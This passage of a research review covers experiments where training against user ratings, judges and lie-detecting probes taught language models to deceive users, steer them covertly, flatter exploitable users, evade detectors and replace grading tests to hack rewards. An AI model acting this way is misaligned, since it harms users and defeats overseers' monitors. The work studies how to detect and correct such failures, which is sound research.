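The models in the study are small and old by the standards of 2026, which could affect the result. A more capable model can earn more of its reward by being right. The rerun with Llama 3.1 is an example, although it changed several things at once. Current models would have still more to gain from being right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini answered 80.6% of hard questions from QuALITY correctly. Members of the public got 51.5% individually, and 61.1% by majority vote when three or more people answered each question.

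A more capable model may also be better at making its remaining errors convincing. Whether training mostly removes failures or makes them harder to detect should therefore depend on the task. Training can remove most failures on questions the model can learn to answer, as it seems to have done with the full passages. If the questions are beyond the model's ability, the reward can rise only if the answers look better, and the evaluators are also more likely to be unable to judge them.

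### Evaluators with AI assistance

Experts miss many errors even when training hasn't made them harder to detect. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted mistakes in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They often noticed a mistake without revising their own ratings, which they changed in 21% of cases where the AI's rating contained a planted mistake and in 17% where it was correct. If developers trained on the experts' revised ratings, many errors that the experts had noticed would go uncorrected.

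Developers could give evaluators an AI assistant, but the assistant may mislead them too. Xu and colleagues recruited more than 420 members of the public through the website Prolific to answer questions on subjects including science, long texts and deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

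Almost all of the reliable improvement came from questions the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.3 points on questions the model got wrong, which could easily be chance, so the assistance didn't clearly help people catch the model's errors. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues also tried dividing each question into smaller ones and giving people only those on which the model had low confidence. This improved accuracy on the reading questions by 25 points but had no effect on accuracy for three sets of questions about deception. For a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people who answered them all correctly would still have missed the deception.

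Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people check individual sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for unaided people. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of the human raters.

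For these difficult sentences, Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the fact-checker's work. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the fact-checker was right. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people with no help, and the two effects roughly canceled out.

Showing only the search results and quotations worked better. When the fact-checker was right, the raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Using these assisted raters for the difficult sentences and the fact-checker for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, better than either alone.

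After the raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the fact-checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Without any help, they averaged 82.7% across all the sentences. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested whether guidance from GPT-4 helps people check GPT-4's own answers, also concludes that it is hard to help people who already know that a system is usually right.

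Invented quotations were one of the main things that fooled Wen and colleagues' evaluators, and software can easily check whether a quotation appears in a passage. That check would not catch real quotations taken out of context. Evidence from an independent search might help with those, but none of the studies of assisted evaluators trained a model to win the evaluators' approval. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, the fact-checker had no incentive to select quotations that would mislead people. If developers trained a model on the assisted raters' verdicts, wrong answers that the raters accepted despite the search would earn the same reward as correct ones.

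## Experiments with simulated users and safety filters

Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot to win approval from other language models playing the part of users. They tried to correct its misbehavior with safety data and with a filter. Neither reliably ended the misbehavior, and in one of their four settings the filter replaced an obvious failure with a subtler one.

They studied users' approval because companies have good reasons to train on it. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks are free to collect, and a chatbot that people enjoy using makes more money. But users may be easier to exploit than the paid raters of ordinary RLHF, because a model usually has no information about the rater but can get a good deal about the user from their conversation.

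### How the training worked

Each main run started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters that had already had safety training, and repeated the same cycle:

1. The model talks to simulated users. Each conversation starts from a different situation, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.
2. A second language model rates each of the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10, as the user would.
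3. The sixteenth of the conversations with the highest ratings count as thumbs-up, and the sixteenth with the lowest count as thumbs-down. Out of 160 conversations, that makes ten of each, and the other 140 are not used.
4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up conversations more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down conversations less likely.
5. The updated model starts the next round, and the cycle continues until the ratings stop rising.

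The training method in step 4 is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). KTO needs only single answers labeled good or bad, which a thumbs-up button can supply, whereas ordinary RLHF needs comparisons between answers. Training raises the ratio of the model's probability for an answer, π(y), to a reference model's probability, π₀(y), if the answer is good and lowers it if the answer is bad. This effect weakens once the ratio has moved far in the right direction. Williams and colleagues call their version iterated because every round uses new conversations with the latest model.

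They built four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the model learned without a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Has a problem such as gambling, drinking or stealing, and wants approval to carry on | To encourage the user |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket, but the booking tool always fails and the user can't see this | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
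| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their political views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The starting model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some advice conversations and in its tendency to agree with users about politics. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as training continued. This is somewhat surprising, because the training could only reinforce replies the model produced, and its earlier safety training made harmful replies rare.

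### Adding safety data

For the first correction, Williams and colleagues mixed conversations from two public safety datasets into every round of training. These datasets pair a better reply with a worse one, which served as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples respectively. In the therapy setting, the model remained almost as harmful even when safety data made up 75% of the training mix.

The same model did better on public benchmarks for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them) and toxicity, but these tests don't much resemble a conversation with someone who wants permission to gamble. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one. Another checks whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it. In the toxicity test, the model completes unfinished sentences.

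The benchmarks often missed this harm even before the correction. Training on exploitable ratings often left the scores unchanged, and in the advice setting the sycophancy score improved while the model's advice got worse. Safety data then made the scores more misleading, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that the correction had worked.

The result is closest to narrowing. The safety data probably improved the model's behavior in situations like those it covered, while users' ratings kept rewarding harmful replies in therapy conversations. The model could fit both the safety data and the ratings because the two kinds of conversation are easy to tell apart. But the harmful replies were still blatant, and an automated judge that read the therapy conversations could recognize most of them.

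The safety data was also generic. It contained no improved versions of the harmful therapy replies, so the experiment doesn't show how well targeted corrections would have worked.

### Filtering with a judge

The second correction was more specific. GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and rejected those in which it judged the chatbot's behavior harmful. Williams and colleagues compared four versions:

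- **Basic:** the judge answers yes or no to a general question about whether the replies are harmful.
- **Constitution:** the judge checks the replies against a long list of principles covering such things as honesty, privacy and professional boundaries.
- **Five-point:** the judge rates harm from 1 to 5, and the filter rejects anything above 2.
- **Negative training:** the judge answers the basic question, but rejected conversations become thumbs-down examples.

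The first three versions only discard what the judge catches, so the model is neither rewarded nor penalized for a caught lie. Negative training is the only version that penalizes the model for being caught. The experiments that use probes and monitors in training also do this.

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was best in every setting. The benefits of the five-point scale and negative training were not additive when the two were combined. The five-point filter was already strict. In their forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues note that its cutoff in the therapy setting was roughly the level of harm the model caused before training.

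The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge worked well, and the conversations it let through were much less harmful than average. But the model still learned to produce harmful replies. By the end of training in the therapy setting, the judge was rejecting almost all conversations.

Williams and colleagues think the model learned from borderline cases. If a user wants to keep gambling, a reply that sympathizes without giving a warning might pass the filter, and the user will rate it above a reply that urges them to stop. Training then favors sympathy over warnings. In the next round, the model sympathizes more, and the most indulgent replies that still pass get the highest ratings. The model can learn that users prefer more indulgence even if no single example is harmful, and it can then give replies more indulgent than any in its training data.

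If this is right, removing harmful examples isn't enough to prevent the behavior. Developers also have to make sure that slightly worse replies don't consistently get higher ratings than slightly better ones, which is much harder.

But the therapy result doesn't support the claim that correction makes failures harder to detect, because the filter caught nearly all of the harmful replies. A developer would have seen from the rising number of rejections that something was wrong, and the same filter could have blocked most of the harmful replies after release.

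In the booking and advice settings, harmful conversations were still common among those that passed the filter. The judge missed the chatbot's gentle steering in both. But the advice model influenced users by leaving out drawbacks even without a filter to evade, so the filter may never have been able to detect that failure. Only the booking setting clearly shows a correction replacing one failure with another that was harder for the filter to detect.

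### The booking result

With the filter, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to raise doubts about the trip or suggest alternatives instead. Some of this steering also appeared without the filter, so the filter wasn't its only cause.

An example with invented numbers shows how a filter can have this effect. Suppose that users rate 160 conversations, and that the filter discards the lies before the thumbs are assigned:

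| What the chatbot does | Conversations | Rating | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that the booking succeeded | 20 | 9 | 10 get a thumbs-up | All discarded |
| Discourages the user from booking | 20 | 7 | Not used | About 10 get a thumbs-up |
| Admits the error | 120 | 3 | 10 get a thumbs-down | About 10 get a thumbs-down |

The filter removes the only behavior rated higher than steering, so steering now gets the thumbs-up, even though the simulated users' opinion of it hasn't changed. Admitting the error still gets the thumbs-down, because the simulated users dislike errors and the filter doesn't reward honesty. A filter that also gave honest error reports a thumbs-up might have produced a different result, but Williams and colleagues didn't try this.

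The judge let the steering through even though it had access to the failed booking attempts, which the user could not see, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

However, the chatbot's instructions made this outcome more likely. It was told that users couldn't see error messages and wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. Every error message also ended with an order not to suggest booking after an error, so a chatbot that steers someone away from booking is partly following instructions. These instructions were the same with and without the filter, so they can't explain why filtering changed the chatbot's behavior. But they may explain why it could so easily replace lying with steering, and a chatbot with more sensible instructions might not have found a replacement so readily.

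The steering also wasn't hard to detect for someone who knew what to look for. GPT-4o-mini missed it when asked whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful in general, but detected it when asked to rate how much the chatbot was trying to talk the user out of booking. Once developers have noticed a new failure, writing a check for it may be easy. But they may not notice it, because their existing check no longer finds anything.

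Users may not notice either. A traveler with no ticket will eventually discover that the chatbot lied, but someone it talked out of a trip may never suspect anything. That person does at least know that they have no booking. The new failure is probably harder to discover but less damaging, and a count of undetected failures would not show the difference in damage.

One published example suggests that the change could also affect a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A user wanted to fly to Bali and had mentioned being worried about monkeys at the temples. When the researchers asked the unfiltered model to write out its reasoning, it wrote that "mentioning the error is not helpful". The filtered model's reasoning didn't refer to the error. It was a plan to acknowledge the worry about monkeys and suggest dates or destinations with fewer of them. The unfiltered model's reasoning reveals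 the concealment, while the filtered model's reads like an attempt to be helpful.

This is only one example, and training never rewarded or penalized the written reasoning. But Williams and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the therapy setting, where the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user and rarely wrote that it was exploiting someone. A monitor that looks for stated bad intentions would miss most such cases.

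### Misbehaving only with exploitable users

In the experiments described so far, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior. Many real therapy patients would prefer an uncomfortable truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. Exploitable users gave high ratings to replies that encouraged their problem, and the others gave high ratings to replies that discouraged it. The chatbot saw notes on each user's character, which described the exploitable ones as gullible or too dependent on its advice.

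The chatbot learned to encourage the exploitable users and to behave properly with everyone else. It did this even when only 2% of users were exploitable, and it treated those users about as badly as when they were far more common. In the forum post, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of exploitable users matters more than their share. A model can learn about a small group of users in the same way that it can learn about Paris, even though very little of its training data is about Paris.

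The model could also identify exploitable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned this distinction even faster. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It made more mistakes in this case, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with the others.

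When 2% of users were exploitable, the benchmark scores were no different from the starting model's. Random checks of real conversations would do only slightly better. Even if the model misbehaved with every exploitable user, a developer who read 100 random conversations would see about two harmful ones and have a 13% chance of seeing none. The benchmarks contained no notes about exploitable users. Replying to a comment on the forum post, one of the researchers guessed that adding such notes would make the scores much worse, but they hadn't tested this.

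The model ended up misbehaving only with a small group of users. Users' ratings alone produced this pattern, which a narrow correction would also produce, because encouragement earned high ratings from one group and low ratings from the other. No developer had found the harmful replies and trained against them. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to misbehave in a small part of its work that is rarely checked, but not that correction moves misbehavior there.

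### Limits of the simulation

The simulated users were language models told what to like. The booking user disliked errors, and the exploitable therapy user wanted approval. The results therefore show what happens if people rate responses this way, but are not evidence that people do. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the setup are unrealistic, including a booking tool that never works and an advice setting in which users who make the harmful choice always enjoy it. They wanted to show that the behavior can emerge and didn't try to estimate how often it would.

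The models were small. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior from the ratings, but that test examined the effect of user feedback, so it's still unclear whether filtering would work better on larger models. GPT-4o-mini was a cheap model even in 2024, and a better judge might have recognized the steering. But a more capable chatbot might also find ways of steering that a better judge would miss.

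Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, but the training became unstable and the models were no more harmful. Such short conversations leave out manipulation that builds up slowly, and a judge has less text to evaluate than in a long conversation.

Most of the results also depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores, which could be sensitive to context. When the researchers removed the notes calling users gullible, GPT-4o-mini stopped rating encouragement of overeating or overspending as harmful. They estimate that this capped the model's score at about 85%. The advice setting has a more direct measure, the share of users who went on to do the harmful thing, but those users were simulated too.

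### Evidence from real users

Williams and colleagues cite cost and ethical problems as reasons not to test this with real people, who would be talking to a chatbot that might learn to harm them. Later work supports some of their assumptions but does not repeat the experiment.

These experiments assume that some people reward harmful replies. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched real conversations with Claude for replies that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, such as by confirming someone's belief that they are being persecuted. In data from users who had submitted feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. This is only a correlation, and users may have liked other things about those conversations. Sharma and colleagues also found that a preference model trained to favor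 helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier ones.

In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. This is well below the 2% in the simulation, but a million rated conversations would still include more than 3,000 such conversations. If the number of exploitable users matters more than their share, that might be enough for a model to learn from, although not every vulnerable user would reward harmful replies.

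A version of this problem reached the public in an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

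The case shows that user feedback can contribute to a failure that a developer's checks miss. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and the failure didn't result from correcting an earlier failure. It also became apparent soon after the update reached all users.

Other evidence suggests that user ratings play a smaller role in sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every stage of training in models whose training data and checkpoints are public. It concludes that most of the sycophancy comes from pre-training and from fine-tuning on example answers, before training on human preferences begins. This fits the political setting, where the model agreed with users before it received any of their ratings. However, the study used preferences from standard datasets, so it doesn't rule out a larger effect from users' own feedback.

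The closest real-world counterpart to the simulation is a Meta study, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand messages. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

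| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model gave high scores to goodbyes, and the chatbot learned to say them. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply, even when the user hadn't finished. Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts.

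Han and colleagues noticed in advance that the reward model sometimes penalized the chatbot for rightly refusing a request, because users rarely react to a refusal with a heart. They tried to filter unsafe examples out of the reward model's training data, but this helped only slightly, just as removing bad examples in the simulation did little to offset users' preferences. They left most of the data in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

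They found the goodbyes by reading conversations and recommend giving hearts less weight to limit the problem. At a weight of 0.1 they no longer saw the repetition and recorded no visible reward hacking, so a check for repeated goodbyes would have passed this version. But it still said "bye" almost three times as often as the version without hearts and asked about half as many follow-up questions, another sign that it tended to close conversations early.

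The experiment didn't penalize the goodbyes directly, so it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have stopped ending conversations early or found another way to do it. As future work, Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, which would remove the reward for an unhelpful goodbye, however it was worded.

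## Experiments that put a detector into training

Most of the booking filters only discarded what they caught, but other researchers have used a detector to lower the reward for what it catches. Some of their models became more honest, while others learned to lie in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended mainly on how many failures the detector caught, how freely the model could try new answers, and how closely training kept it to its original behavior.

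### A lie detector that influences the ratings

Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a user's question and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app mistakenly recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

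The imagined company in the experiment has cheap raters, who prefer lies they don't recognize, and expensive raters, who recognize lies and reject them. It trains the probe on the 5% of examples that the expensive raters have labeled, then sends those raters only the answers that the probe flags.

Having experts read only the answers the probe flags saves a lot of money if lies are rare. Suppose one answer in 100 is a lie, and the probe catches 80% of lies with a false alarm rate of 1%. The experts then read fewer than 2% of the answers but see 80% of the lies. If they picked the same number of answers at random, they would see fewer than 2% of the lies on average.

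The experiment simulated the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. With the reward values given earlier, an uncaught lie has a 73% chance of being chosen over the truth, and a caught lie has a 12% chance. The probe influenced training only through these choices.

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the answers that the raters chose. They then continued with one of two methods:

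- **GRPO** (group relative policy optimization) is the form of reinforcement learning described earlier, which compares each answer with the average of its group. A reward model fitted to the raters' choices supplies the scores. GRPO is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written.
- **DPO** (direct preference optimization) uses the stored pairs of answers. It makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, without a reward model. DPO is off-policy, because the model learns from answers that came from elsewhere and never tries out its own.

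GPT-4o then judged the trained models' answers to new questions, independently of the probe.

### When training produced honesty

Models trained with GRPO were mostly honest if the probe caught more than 90% of lies, but more than 85% of their answers were deceptive when it caught less than roughly 70 to 75%. Models trained with DPO lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic catch rates, and that share rose gradually as the probe got worse.

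| Model | Detector's catch rate | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama model | – | 22% |
| After GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| After GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| After DPO | 82% | 15% |

Most of the original model's lies were trivial or told in scenarios where outsiders had taken control of the assistant and were forcing it to lie.

The result at 57% is a clear case of adaptation. If that detector caught the original model's lies at its usual rate, it would miss about 9 in every 100 answers. After training, it missed almost all of the 93. Cheap raters would have rewarded lies even without the detector, but the detector didn't remove that incentive, and training reinforced the lies it couldn't catch.

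At 95%, lies fell by nearly two thirds. It is less certain that undetected lies fell too. By the same calculation, the detector would miss only about one of the original model's 22 lies. The trained model's answers scored very similarly to honest answers, so the detector may have missed most of the remaining eight. GPT-4o's labels aren't reliable enough to settle the question, because they differed from human labels 9% of the time and some of those eight answers may not have been lies.

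Many of the evasive model's lies scored below the threshold used in training but well above truthful answers, so a developer could still have flagged them by lowering the threshold, though this would have caused more false alarms. Lowering the threshold would cause even more false alarms for the DPO model in the table, because 85% of its answers were truthful. The lower threshold would also be less useful as a check if the developer then trained against it.

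### Comparison with the predicted incentives

These results fall between the two earlier predictions from the reward values. For a model that lies without regard to the detector, lying raises the average reward only at catch rates below a third. Yet the GRPO models lied in most of their answers at catch rates close to 70%. This raised their reward only because they had learned to tell lies that the detector missed.

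The other prediction was that at the optimum for β = 0.1, Cundy and Gleave's default, almost every answer would be an uncaught lie. But in the experiment, models trained with a detector that caught 90% of lies were mostly honest, so training must have stopped far short of the optimum.

The reward model accounts for some of the shortfall. Cundy and Gleave tried a more accurate one that learned from the true reward values instead of the raters' choices. It recognized about 55% of the uncaught lies when the detector caught 70% of lies, but about 35% when the detector caught 88%, because it had fewer examples to learn from. Over the same range, the share of the trained model's answers that contained lies fell from about 90% to about 25%, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model's accuracy alone can explain such a large change. Lying may also reinforce itself, because training has many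 more uncaught lies to reward once they become common among the model's answers.

The more accurate reward model also required a higher catch rate before training produced honesty. A detector that is good enough today could therefore become inadequate as reward models improve.

### Exploration and the KL penalty

DPO gave the model little opportunity to find out which lies the detector would miss. A model that simply copied the raters' overall preferences would lie in 12% of its answers with a perfect detector, rising gradually to 73% with no detector. The DPO models followed this trend much more closely than the GRPO models did. Cundy and Gleave think the DPO models had learned how often raters preferred lies but not how to tailor a lie to the detector. The booking chatbot learned from its own new conversations, so it could explore as the GRPO models did.

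DPO usually gives worse results than on-policy training, so developers would pay for this protection with a less capable model.

The KL penalty mattered most when the detector was mediocre. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, roughly 90% of answers were uncaught lies when β was below 0.05, and the writing got worse as β fell further. Raising β brought the share of deceptive answers toward zero. With a detector that caught 91% of lies, β made much less difference. The direction of these results matches the theory. However, developers often use very weak KL penalties when they train reasoning models, and Cundy and Gleave question whether a penalty as strong as theirs would be practical at that scale.

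### Larger models

Model size could affect these results in either direction. Probes generally work better on larger models, but larger reward models may also learn more precisely which lies the detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) repeated the GRPO-style training on Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, adjusting the KL penalty during training so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference model.

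With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deceptive answers fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. A similar but noisier trend appeared in Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. To compare all the models consistently, Hollinsworth and colleagues counted a lie as undetected unless the probe assigned at least a 99.9% probability that it was a lie, so a lower threshold would catch some of the lies in that 14%.

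The larger reward models were no harder to exploit, and with the weaker detectors they were better at scoring uncaught lies above honest answers. But the larger language models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL penalty kept them close to that behavior. These two influences on the final rate of undetected lies were about equally strong. The encouraging trend therefore depends partly on starting with an honest model, and might not hold for a large model that had already learned to lie.

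Unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than size. Probes trained on a different dataset led to about as few undetected lies, but in the Qwen experiments they wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers when they caught 90% of lies. False alarms also increased when a probe trained on other models' answers was used on the model's own. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such a probe flagged more than half of truthful answers at high catch rates.

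False alarms would be an even greater concern if the company rejected every flagged answer without consulting the experts. Cundy and Gleave tried this and saw signs that lying increased again when the catch rate rose above 90%, possibly because the penalties for honest answers gave the model information about the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such problem at a larger scale, even when the detector flagged about half the truthful answers.

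All these experiments create an unusually strong incentive to lie. An uncaught lie always gets a higher reward than the truth, and raters never have to choose between two honest answers of different quality, as real raters usually do. But every lie also contradicts something in the conversation, which makes it easier to detect than a lie about facts stored only in the model.

The setup also protects the probe by having it read the activations of a fixed copy of the original model as that copy processes an answer from the model in training. Training can therefore change which answers the model gives, but not how the probe scores a particular answer.

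### Monitors that penalize reward hacking directly

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, removed that protection. Their probes read the activations of the model as it changed, and a flagged answer lost points immediately. They also tested automated judges, which read only the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on three tasks with flawed rewards:

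| Task | What the model should do | How it can hack the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve difficult programming problems | Replace the tests that grade its program |
| Medical chat | Answer a patient's question correctly | Agree with the patient's mistaken suggestion |
| Biography | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph | Invent facts to add detail |

In the coding task, the researchers could count hacks by running the original tests, without relying on the monitor. They repeated each experiment ten times, each time with the training data in a different order. A run counted as hacking if hacked answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers dropped below half its starting level.

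In every run without a monitor, the model learned to hack the coding task. It still did so in most runs where a probe or judge penalized suspected hacks, even though these monitors were accurate when tested beforehand. The models were also much worse at programming than a model trained without the loophole.

To test whether the monitors' accuracy was the problem, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random. If the monitor is right 90% of the time, a hack earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that runs, and loses 3 if flagged, for an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt earned an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, minus 0.3 for false alarms, or 1.25. Hacking therefore earns less than an honest attempt,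 and the model can't change that because nothing about an answer predicts when the monitor will be wrong.

At 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for a hack and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Yet the simulated monitor with 70% accuracy suppressed hacking at least as well as the real monitors, which were at least that accurate before training. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform during training, when the model can learn the pattern of its errors.

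### How training wears out a monitor

A probe's catch rate can fall because the model produces more of the hacks that the probe already missed, or because training changes how the probe scores the same text. Wong and colleagues separated the two effects by scoring each answer twice, once using the original model's activations and once using the trained model's. The model first learned to produce hacks that the probe was already bad at catching. Once hacking had become common, the probe also gave the same answers lower scores on the trained model's activations than on the original's. This second change is more worrying because it might also damage other tools that read the model's activations, without any visible change in its answers.

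A probe can become less reliable even when the correction appears to have worked. Wong and colleagues built another probe from hacks produced in three unmonitored runs of the coding task. This probe suppressed hacking in repeats of those three runs and in seven new runs. But in the new runs, its scores dropped by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as the ordinary probe's had. A developer who measured only the rate of hacking would not have noticed the decline.

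Judges also became less accurate during training, including judges that had played no part in it. In three runs against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models, which judged the same answers with the same instructions, fell by 30 to 34%. A second judge kept in reserve is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, at least if it resembles the first. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or different instructions might have prevented these losses in accuracy.

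Four judges of different strength did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy as training went on. Models trained against the strongest judge solved 19.4% of the programming problems afterwards, compared with 12.7% for those trained against the weakest. Letting judges reason before giving a verdict improved one and made another worse.

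### How strongly to apply a monitor

A developer can make a monitor more influential by increasing the penalty, lowering the threshold or making the penalty proportional to the monitor's score. Wong and colleagues measured influence by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps of training. More influential monitors suppressed more hacking (a correlation of −0.65 between influence and the share of runs that hacked). More influential probes also caused larger drops in their own scores, although the correlation was weaker (−0.24).

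With small or infrequent penalties, the model still learned to hack and had no need to evade the monitor. A double-strength penalty proportional to the score caused 40% of runs to collapse, and the model stopped solving the problems. The penalty was so large a part of the reward that avoiding it increased the reward more than doing the task did.

Developers can also use a monitor to screen answers, dropping flagged ones from training, as the booking filter did. With probes, screening completely prevented the drop in scores for the same text. It did not prevent hacks that the probe had missed from the start, so the model still learned to hack in some runs. With judges, screening had no advantage.

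An earlier benchmark, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), reported more favorable results for penalties. Its best methods performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking, although results varied between runs. In preliminary runs on the coding task, penalties stopped hacking more reliably than screening did, but inaccurate penalties hurt the model's programming more. Even screening with perfect labels let hacking rise slightly, to 0.9% of answers. The model kept tampering with the tests in otherwise correct answers, which the screen didn't remove, and this habit apparently led to occasional hacks.

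Those preliminary runs also tested a probe penalty, which eliminated hacking, but each method had only three runs, with half as many training steps as in the later coding experiments. The later experiments also used a different probe, so the difference in results can't be attributed to longer training alone, but it does show that a few short successful runs are weak evidence that a method works.

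### Redesigned monitors

Wong and colleagues drew several possible improvements from the coding experiments and tried them on the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds, replaced some difficult problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. For probes, they replaced penalties with screening.

Easier problems reduce hacking because the model can get more reward by doing the task properly. On the easiest version of the coding task, where the model could already solve about half the problems, it learned to hack in 60% of unmonitored runs, compared with all of them on the hardest version. Doubling the length of training on the easiest version made little difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking.

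The ICML 2026 conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that the redesigned monitors cut hacking in the medical and biography tasks from 70–100% to 0%. The full paper gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Monitor | Effect before the redesign | Change in hacking after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Probe | None | −22.4 points |
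| Medical chat | Judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography | Probe | None | −9 points |
| Biography | Judge | None | −86.2 points |

These changes are relative to training without a monitor. In the medical task, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of performance. In the biography task, the judge suppressed hacking completely, but the probe mostly failed. It caught 68% of hacks in the data used to build it but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

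The medical task also shows that a model can learn a failure even when good behavior earns more reward. Agreeing with a patient's mistake earned 0.5 points and a correct answer earned 1, yet the unmonitored model still became sycophantic. Half of the patients' suggestions were correct, so a model that always agreed would earn 0.75 on average. To do better by answering on its own, a model would have to get more than roughly three quarters of the questions right. The failure can therefore be worth learning for a weak model, but a more capable model might not learn it.

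Wong and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered without reasoning first, and they used far larger judges. Developers of the most capable models can't assume they will have a judge so much stronger than the model it oversees. On the other hand, none of these tasks was designed to reward evasion. The hacks arose from flaws in the reward, and the penalties then gave the models an incentive to avoid the monitor.

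*The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), another experiment with probes, also found that training produced honest models in some cases and evasive ones in others. Hollinsworth and colleagues summarize it as showing that a strong enough KL penalty or probe penalty prevents evasion. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that the scores of more influential probes drop more, unless the penalty strength that prevents evasion depends on the task.

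### Monitoring written reasoning

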